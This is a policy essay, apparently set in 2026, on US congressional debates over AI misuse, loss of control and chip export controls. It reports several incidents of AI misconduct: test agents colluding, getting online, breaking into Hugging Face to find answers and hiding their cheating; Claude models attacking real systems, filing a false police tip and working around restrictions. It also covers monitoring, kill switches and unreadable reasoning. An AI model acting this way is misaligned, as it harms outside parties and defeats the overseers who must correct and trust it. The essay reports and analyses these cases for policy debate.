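If a model helped someone kill 500 people, the victims' families could sue the developer. They would have to show that the developer's carelessness caused the deaths, even though another person chose to kill. If they won, they could not collect more than the company had.

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack by half a percentage point. It prevents $50 million of expected damage each year, so it is worth buying. If courts could never recover more than $1 billion from the developer, the safeguard would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $5 million a year, and a company that considered only its own finances would not buy it.

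Companies also consider losses other than court awards. A developer whose model contributed to a massacre would lose customers and staff and might face a ban, so its total loss could be much larger than any award. Critics can also point out that makers of computers and search engines don't pay for their users' crimes. And developers don't receive all the benefits of their models, just as they don't bear all the costs. When a bank uses a model to repair a security flaw, its customers are safer but pay the developer nothing.

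The premise only has to show that a developer has too little reason to buy safeguards that mainly protect strangers from rare disasters. The objections leave that claim mostly intact, although they show that the premise cannot prove that developers release too much overall.

### How uneven the voluntary safeguards are

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top danger level in the company's own safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* quotes the rules, which define a model as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the rating and the model's broad release on the same day, with stronger protections and wider monitoring. In August 2026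 OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Anthropic instead let only vetted people and organizations use Mythos 5.1 directly, and gave the public a version with more safeguards. Each company may have judged its own case correctly, but what matters for the misuse argument is that each decided for itself about a risk to the public, under rules it had written and could rewrite.

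Practice varies more widely in biology. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a warning from researchers at several universities that developers of specialized biological models often release them without basic safety assessments. Even the large companies' safeguards have been unreliable. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, which used models from 2025, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused.

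Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had disrupted five cases, between December and August, in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, people sought help making dangerous viruses more potent in the laboratory. The company did not treat the cases as signs of an imminent attack, since legitimate scientists do similar work, but Bettelheim and Owens quote its conclusion that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" routinely got around its access controls. Anthropic found these cases because it was looking for them, and a developer that keeps no records of use would have no such cases to disclose.

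House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, drew the opposite lesson from the companies' conduct. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," Roll Call quoted him as saying in September 2026. He has a point about the leading firms, which have spent heavily on safeguards that no federal law required. Some variation between companies is also sensible because their models differ. But his confidence is harder to extend to the least careful company, and attackers can choose to use that company's models.

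### The Romney group's framework and bill

The misuse argument had reached the Senate well before Mythos. On 16 April 2024, Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and independent Angus King of Maine proposed a framework covering biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), from Senator King's office, called it the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks from advanced AI. It applied only to models more advanced than any that then existed, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, and it left open whether an agency or a coordinating body would be in charge.

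The senators asked for comments on their framework. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) praised the effort and asked them to cover loss of control too, arguing that a powerful system could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people. The senators continued to address only misuse.

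They introduced their bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), on 19 December 2024, with Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, as a fifth sponsor. The bill cites testimony at a September 2023 Senate hearing that the government might lack the authority to deal with such risks. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official with a background in national security. The office would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, were accessible to users in the United States, and were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and hacking.

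Before deploying such a model, a developer would have had to test it with the office's own evaluation and submit the results. The office could then spend up to 90 days on a review. If it found "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security, it could prohibit deployment. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the secretary of commerce, who would have 90 days to decide. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would also have had to check the identity of foreign customers.

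The evaluation directly tested uplift. The office had to set a baseline, which the bill defined as a person's ability to create a threat without a covered frontier model, and then measure how much the new model added. The design was sensible, but help from models below the compute threshold counted as part of the baseline, so every release of a capable small model would make the next large one look less dangerous.

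The sponsors introduced the bill about two weeks before that Congress ended, too late for any committee to act on it, and Romney was retiring. The bill lapsed in January 2025.

### Would a federal duty lower the risk?

Nobody can answer this from experience, because Congress has never enacted such a duty and California's law has been in force for less than a year. S. 5616 shows how such a duty could hinder defenders. It defined deployment as giving anyone outside the company access to a model, so Glasswing would have counted. The office could have opened a review lasting up to 90 days of a program meant to give defenders a head start. A law could avoid this by letting developers share a model with vetted defenders while officials examine it. Without such a provision, the harm to cybersecurity might well exceed the benefit.

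President Trump replies that the government already has enough criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Federal law does make it a crime to develop a biological weapon or break into a computer, and those laws apply whatever model the offender used, which is an advantage over any compute threshold. But criminal law works mostly by threatening punishment afterward, which means little to someone who expects to die in the attack or to a foreign officer whose government won't extradite him. Criminal law also doesn't require developers to test their models. An executive who carelessly releases a model without knowing of any plot has probably committed no crime.

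A stronger form of the reply is that government should guard the materials and leave the models alone. An attacker who has a good protocol still needs supplies, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. Screening would work against users of every model, including models that American law can't reach. It does nothing about hacking, though, which requires only a computer. Screening also gets harder if models learn to help customers disguise their orders, an ability Anthropic already tests for. In biology, there is a good case for both guarding the materials and regulating the models.

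The hardest objection is that a duty on American firms may only inconvenience them while attackers turn to open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Developers already reason similarly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the Beam model gave a novice more help with planning a biological weapon than Kimi K3, an already available Chinese model. Beam gave less help in that sample, but the difference was not statistically significant and the trial covered only one pathogen. Developers who use this kind of test hold their models only to the standard of the most permissive one on the market.

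S. 5616 tried to address open release by expressly including it in the definition of deployment. Its terms also covered any large model that Americans could use, whoever had trained it. But an order from the Commerce Department would have little effect on a developer in Beijing, and no government can recall a model's files once thousands of people have copied them.

If the most capable models appear first at a few American companies, a duty on those companies still delays attackers' access to the same abilities for as long as open models lag behind. In cybersecurity, even a few months' delay is useful because software makers can use it to fix vulnerabilities. In biology, the same delay is much less useful unless governments act during it, for instance by improving DNA screening or stockpiling treatments. The open-weight objection therefore reduces the benefit of a federal duty without removing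 it, though very little would be left if open models caught up completely.

### Why security hawks accept this argument

Politicians who put military strength and foreign threats first have accepted the misuse argument more readily than other warnings about AI, largely because it concerns enemies they already worry about and doesn't depend on whether a machine could have goals of its own. They only have to judge what a tool can do, as government laboratories have long done for weapons. The findings in S. 5616 rely on warnings from the Defense Department, the State Department and the intelligence agencies, which carry weight with members who would ignore a philosopher or a technology executive.

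The remedies are familiar too, since checking foreign customers and reviewing a sensitive product before release both resemble what the government does with exports of military technology. *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (2024), from Senator King's office, pointed out that he sat on the Armed Services Committee and was co-chair of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a federal panel on cyber defense. A senator could support the bill without seeming to be against AI, because its title promised American dominance and its text said that the industry should keep its advantage over foreign adversaries.

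National security specialists largely share the concern. Bettelheim and Owens reported that the Institute for Security and Technology polled over a hundred of them, and 70 percent believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. The poll measures opinion among people whose job is to think about threats, and the laboratory trials are better evidence of uplift. But legislators often hear from these experts, and few legislators read trials.

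After Mythos, more members of Congress spoke about testing. Senator Hawley told Roll Call in September 2026 that the administration was already doing some informal testing, which he welcomed, and that he wanted "a little more process around it". Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called for independent testing and strong federal standards. Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, rejected Trump's description of the danger as a hoax but wanted the industry to write the first rules and Congress to turn some of them into law.

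After the November elections, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, raised the subject in his party's leadership contest. In a letter of 19 November to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, he asked for a "day-one plan" that would include outside evaluation of models and measures against cyber and biological risks (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also suggested that Congress consider banning AI systems from improving themselves without human control, a proposal that the misuse argument alone would not support.

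## The argument from loss of control

Senator Hickenlooper's suggested ban addresses the danger that an AI system might do great harm without anyone asking it to. People who fear this point out that AI systems sometimes act against their instructions. They add that the systems' abilities are growing faster than anyone's means of supervising them, and that some future failure could be irreversible. They conclude that the government should make competing companies slow down, because the companies will not do so enough on their own.

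### Where loss of control begins

If a criminal tells a model to empty a bank account, that is misuse. If the model empties the account because a software fault moved a decimal point, that is a malfunction. If the model takes the money to help it finish another task, although its instructions forbid theft, and the people running it cannot readily stop it, that is loss of control. A 2025 Anthropic report on its models covered harm that comes largely from a model's own actions and excluded harm that people intend, as in the first case.

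Loss of control can be hard to distinguish from malfunction. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic's Claude models got into the real systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes this to a malfunction, because the test environments were misconfigured. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*.

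On those facts, malfunction seems the right word. But Anthropic later edited the record of one test to make it clearer that the target was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. The misconfiguration explains how the model reached a real company, but it doesn't fully explain why the model kept going. OpenAI's models strayed from the exercise, hid evidence and worked with other agents, and Anthropic pointed out that its own models never did any of these things.

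### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The models ran as agents, meaning each copy could take many steps on its own to complete a task. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to exchange messages and get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Chris Painter, president of the nonprofit evaluator METR, later told a Senate subcommittee that about 10,000 agents had taken the test. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the break-in, as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

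The agents were trying to score well on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already found the expected answer by cheating, but some carried on because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had got it. The break-in earned them no extra points. Confusion about what was allowed doesn't fully explain the attack, since one agent called it "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning and then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Painter testified that agents also spent days trying to conceal their cheating.

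The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

Whether this was loss of control depends on what "readily" means. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training, and an OpenAI team saw some of this behavior later that month. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, the day a security alert drew attention to the activity. It could stop the agents once it understood what they were doing, but that was more than two months after the first message.

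Within days of OpenAI disclosing its role on 21 July, members of both parties had introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" for advanced AI, Semafor reported. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to have the FRONTIER Act include language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On 9 September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill that Gottheimer's office says would help businesses and federal agencies find and stop rogue agents inside their own networks (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026).

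Senator Hawley made the most use of the incident. He opened an investigation, sent OpenAI 16 questions and called the company "reckless" for not acting more drastically once its researchers knew that agents had gone rogue (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). On 30 September he chaired a hearing titled "Rogue AI", which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, also introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

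### Anthropic's October disclosure

On 9 October Anthropic reported a different set of unintended actions, on real websites. The best-known case occurred on 18 July, when the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model filled it in and claimed to have seen someone matching the description, although the website gave none. Its instructions had forbidden purchases, logins and anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

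The false tip did little damage because it went into the site's spam and never reached investigators. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, and they called the delay "unacceptable". In other cases, Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers, bypassed restrictions to reach paid data, and submitted forms on another government website when they should have stopped. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations while it checked its monitoring.

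The police tip is closer to a malfunction than to loss of control, since the instructions left a gap. The other cases are better evidence for the argument. Anthropic called most of them "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task. OpenAI, a competitor, blamed much the same habit in its own models for the Hugging Face incident.

The disclosure came too late to support the September letters and bills. Hawley's hearing had taken place nine days earlier, and the House was away until after the election. Anthropic did brief the White House on the cases involving government agencies. Hickenlooper's letter in November cited expert warnings but did not cite either company's incidents.

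### The September warnings

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after four months, giving up his equity. He wrote on X that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*).

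Two researchers still at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads work there on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years". Current and former OpenAI employees also voiced fears about the company's products that week. Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that people had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but that this time important staff who had stayed publicly endorsed the warning.

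Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, then called for action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, said he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session. On the television program *The View*, Senator Cruz pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks", according to *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

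Hawley's letter to Altman cited the warnings and said that three Anthropic researchers had put the risk above 10 percent. In the posts that news reports quoted, only Hubinger gave that figure, and he called it his personal view. The warnings are good evidence that some of the people closest to the technology are frightened, and Coxon's sacrifice suggests that he meant what he wrote. But the warnings contained no new measurements, and their forecasts could still be wrong.

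### Supervision, irreversible failures and competition

The incidents support the first premise, that systems sometimes act against instructions, well. The others need more than the incidents.

Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, told Hawley's hearing that frontier systems were gaining abilities faster than researchers were improving the tools to monitor or control them. Fortune (2026) reported that METR could not confidently assess GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident, because the model tried to cheat so often.

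One important way to supervise a model is to read the reasoning it writes while it works. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before models communicated in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months," because researchers had already seen partly unreadable reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before. He thought that training other models to translate it would be "a very brittle solution".

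Supervision is improving too. OpenAI reconstructed much of the July incident from its agents' written reasoning and used what it learned to build better monitors. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on earlier tests in which models resorted to blackmail. No agreed scale exists for comparing progress in supervision with progress in ability, so the second premise remains a matter of judgment, though the two-month delay at OpenAI supports it.

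The gap could widen quickly if AI systems took over the work of improving AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Hobbhahn thought leading companies might have fully automated AI researchers within two years. At the same hearing, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned about companies putting "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs". Each round of self-improvement would leave people with less direct knowledge of the systems they were supervising.

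The claim about irreversible failures has the least direct evidence. A company can replace stolen credentials and rebuild its servers, but advocates of the argument worry about failures it couldn't undo, such as a system copying itself onto machines its developer doesn't control, or acquiring enough money and allies to resist being switched off. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, entering real-world systems and resisting shutdown. OpenAI's agents later did several of these things on a small scale.

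Congress often waits for a serious accident before it legislates, but extinction could not be repaired afterward, so even a small chance of it matters. If Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent over a decade were a hundred times too high, the chance would still be 0.1 percent, or 340,000 expected deaths in a country of 340 million people.

That calculation warrants caution because nobody can verify a probability of 0.1 percent any better than one of 10 percent, and people could apply the same reasoning to almost any imaginable disaster. The calculation makes a stronger case for light precautions, such as monitoring, than for burdensome ones, such as a long pause.

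The last premise, about competition, is partly wrong as usually stated, because OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down without a law requiring it. OpenAI delayed some of its most advanced training after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic briefly halted training after its own. But these were short pauses after embarrassing events, at companies preparing to sell shares to the public. A developer that stopped for a year would probably lose customers to one that didn't, and an agreement among rivals to stop together could raise antitrust problems. OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). It may be willing to accept limits if its rivals have to accept them too, or it may want to help write the rules.

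### From "the effect on jobs" to "rogue AI agent swarms"

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Blumenthal read Altman his old statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," Blumenthal suggested. Biden's order that year listed the evasion of human control among its examples of AI risks, but few legislators discussed loss of control. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted AI developers to register with an independent agency, and Blumenthal planned more hearings to help colleagues understand the technology, according to *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year's end*.

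The Romney group left loss of control out of its 2024 bill, even though MIRI had asked for it to be included. S. 2938, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, covered loss of control and scheming. But their announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Josh Hawley, 2025), emphasized national security, civil liberties and labor protections.

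A year later, the same two senators made rogue AI central to their case. In a letter asking congressional leaders for a vote on the bill, they wrote that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do to "our cyber infrastructure". They added, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

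The passages Solender quoted are about hacking, and a senator could agree with them without believing that AI might kill everyone. This is probably why the incidents changed the debate more than years of theoretical argument had. The incidents involved a named victim and a kind of harm that legislators already understood.

In the November letter from his office, Senator Hickenlooper went further, suggesting a ban to keep AI systems from advancing "beyond our ability to control them". He called the possible consequences of such an advance "irreversible". He made AI safety one of three priorities for his party, alongside affordability and accountability. But he asked only that the ban be considered and did not define what it would cover. AI systems already do a growing share of the programming at AI companies, so a statute would have to specify how much of the work people must direct or approve.

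### Doubts about the danger

President Trump rejected the warnings. He said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction, and four days later he posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", which he compared to the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Roll Call reported that he also called it a "sick conspiracy". To support this claim, he asked in the post when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

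People usually take a request for costly regulation as a sign of sincerity, so the suspicion that AI companies have other motives depends on some hidden benefit to them. From the left, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money so fast that finances, more than safety, might explain their interest in a slowdown. From the right, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, complained that Anthropic was inviting Americans to share in its growth through a stock offering while warning that its technology might end humanity, according to *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策* (李). Executives may well have mixed motives. But the objection is weaker against Coxon, who gave up his equity, and it does not cast doubt on a break-in that the victim confirmed.

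Speaker Johnson took a milder position, calling the claims about AI wiping out humanity overstated. One senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, also disagreed with Coxon ("I think he's wrong") and told Solender that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of the people who make them. A top Pentagon official also rejected the warning, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, although senior scientists at rival companies supported it.

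The computer scientist Cal Newport was skeptical for a different reason. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he recalled a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That prediction failed, which is a good reason to distrust confident timelines. Skeptics can make a stronger case from Anthropic's own assessment that the behavior in its cybersecurity tests is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack. OpenAI's test also involved hacking, and its models had reduced safeguards. Neither company's tests show how often a model would behave this way in an ordinary office.

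### Doubts about the remedy

A person can believe the danger is real and still oppose what Congress might do about it. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but argued at Hawley's hearing that China would not join a pause. Johnson's objection to a moratorium was similar and would hold even if he were wrong about the risk. The anonymous Democrat who dismissed Coxon's prediction nevertheless supported a select committee on AI.

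Some critics complained that the warnings came without a plan. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, faulted Coxon for not explaining what anyone should do. Wimbish and Dayen would rather use existing laws, as a nonprofit did in September when it sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The nonprofit is seeking an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, testified that existing law might cover the incident but that criminal statutes traditionally require proof of human intent, which is hard to find when no human chose the target. He suggested strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

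Technical limits are a harder problem for legislators. Semafor warned that a capable model might resist a kill switch by copying itself or disabling the switch. If nobody has a reliable way to supervise models whose reasoning people can't read, Congress can't create one by requiring it. It could require the measures Hobbhahn recommended, including independent evaluations throughout development, stronger monitoring, and keeping models' reasoning open to inspection. The July incident supports monitoring in particular, because OpenAI stopped its agents soon after it noticed them.

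The incident also exposes a weakness in bills that apply only when a company releases a model. The model mainly responsible was for internal research, and OpenAI never intended to release it. A review before public release, such as the one in the Romney group's bill, would have happened after the incident, if at all.

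## The race with China as an argument for and against regulation

Senator Ernst's objection that China would not join a pause assumes that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI, and few members of Congress dispute that. Speaker Johnson therefore opposes regulating AI companies. For the same reason, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wants to stop the chipmaker Nvidia from selling its best products to Chinese customers.

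### From one premise to opposite conclusions

Johnson's reasoning could be called the speed argument. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain a large military and economic advantage.
2. China is close enough behind to take the lead.
3. Safety duties would slow American developers and leave Chinese ones free to carry on.
4. The lost time would be long enough to cost the United States its lead.

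Some Republicans cite the race with China as a reason for Congress not to regulate AI. Johnson told reporters on 15 September 2026 that there could be no moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China", Roll Call reported. President Trump had posted the day before that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. His December 2025 order against state AI laws described a race with adversaries that American companies could win only without cumbersome regulation. Senator Cruz made the same argument against state regulation in 2025, when he championed a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which failed.

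The protection argument, which Senator Jim Banks makes, shares the first two steps but then considers what the lead consists of. An American developer is ahead because it has better chips, better trained models and better methods. A rival can buy or smuggle the chips, steal the model weights, and copy some of the methods. The companies that own these things would suffer only part of the harm from losing them, and a chipmaker earns money by selling to the rival. So the government has to control exports and require security. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from the senator's office, quotes him as saying that the race depends on advanced chips and "the winner will determine the future of global military superiority".

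A politician can support strict rules for exports and none for safety. But the arguments for these two positions conflict over whether government control of American technology companies makes them lose their lead. In September 2026, trade groups whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google used the speed argument against a bill to track chips, even though the bill's purpose was to beat China. They wrote to congressional leaders that "merely creating the impression" of deeper government control over American technology was harmful, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

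People also disagree about what being ahead of China means. For Banks, it means having more computing power and better models. For Nvidia and much of the Trump administration, it also means that the world, including China, builds its AI on American products. Selling a good chip to a Chinese company hurts the United States by Banks's measure but may help it by Nvidia's, because Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, loses the sale.

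### The GAIN AI Act and the H200 decision

Banks's first attempt was the GAIN AI Act of 2025. To get a license to export advanced AI chips to China or another country under a US arms embargo, a chipmaker would have had to certify that American customers had a right of first refusal. The Senate added the measure to its version of the annual defense bill, which it passed 77 to 20 in October 2025, as Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported.

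Microsoft, which buys these chips in huge numbers, supported the measure. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, urged Senate Republicans to drop it. The administration thought it would undermine a strategy of flooding global markets with American technology, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the measure would cover even the older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules.

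The House version of the defense bill had no such provision, and negotiators left it out of the final text. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called this a "massive lobbying win" for Nvidia.

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a quarter of the proceeds. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained barred from sale to China. The Commerce Department published a rule for the sales in January 2026, and Banks's office says the rule adopted the core principles of the GAIN AI Act. If so, part of Banks's policy took effect even though he lost the vote, but the administration can rewrite the rule.

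Nvidia's H200 sales in China have been small so far. The government granted licenses in May, but Nvidia said they had drawn little interest, and the sales made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the second quarter.

### Three bills on chips

Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to President Trump's approval of H200 sales within two weeks with the AI OVERWATCH Act. The bill would have Congress review chip sales roughly as it reviews arms sales, and would cover any processor at least as capable as Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip than the H200 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval*, 2025). Mast said the bill would keep advanced chips away from "Chinese commie spies" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act*, 2026).

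Under Mast's bill, the administration would notify Congress before approving a sale to China, Russia, Iran or a few other countries. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale by a joint resolution of disapproval, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would normally have to override a veto to stop a sale the president wanted. Congress has reviewed arms sales since 1976 and has never blocked one with such a resolution.

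The bill's flat ban on Blackwell sales matters more, because it would need no further vote. Mast's committee approved a ban of at least two years on 21 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) predicted that the bill would open a rift with the White House.

Banks introduced a Senate version on 30 April with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more senators from each party joined them. *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement by the hawkish foreign policy advocacy group FDD Action, describes the bill's main requirements. The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before licensing advanced AI chips for a country of concern, and certify that the sale would not leave American customers short. The version in the Senate's defense bill also requires that sales not help unauthorized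 people use the chips remotely, and it rules out blanket approvals.

Banks presents the bill as support for Trump, since it would write Trump's ban on Blackwell exports into law. It would also stop Trump from lifting the ban in a trade deal, which is surely part of the bill's appeal to Warren.

The Chip Security Act, from Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, addresses chip smuggling. According to his office, the bill would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way to verify their location within six months of enactment. Exporters would also have to tell the government if they learned that someone had diverted or tampered with the chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42 to 0 in March.

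One proposed way to check a chip's location uses the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometers away, because light travels that far in 5 milliseconds and the signal has to go both ways. A chip that replied to a server in Singapore this quickly could not be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because the network might be congested. The check also doesn't identify who is using the chip, so a chip in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were renting computing time on it.

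The third bill, the MATCH Act, covers the machines that make chips. Its lead sponsor is Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, is a cosponsor. Under the bill, the United States would work with allies to keep this equipment from Chinese chip factories and would apply American controls to the companies of any ally that refused. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, a Dutch manufacturer of this equipment. Beijing objects to all three bills (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

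These bills act on only part of the protection argument, because they would do a lot about chips but very little about model weights or methods. California's SB 53, a state safety law, at least requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. On this point, it has done more to help the US in the race with China than the federal bills that mention China.

### The defense bill in December 2026

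In July the managers of the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027 put all three measures into their main package of amendments. They had cut the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months, according to a news item reproduced in *Tech* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. The bill stalled after Democrats voted against opening debate because of the war with Iran and the bill's cost, and by September the Senate had postponed it until after the elections. The House version had no chip provisions, as in 2025.

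On 1 December House members questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, in private for more than 11 hours. On 3 December he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. He conceded that "Computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators also pressed him about sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, and his relationship with one of its former executives. Senator Warren said the main question was how he had spent years "putting America's national security at risk" for profit and why the government had let him (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

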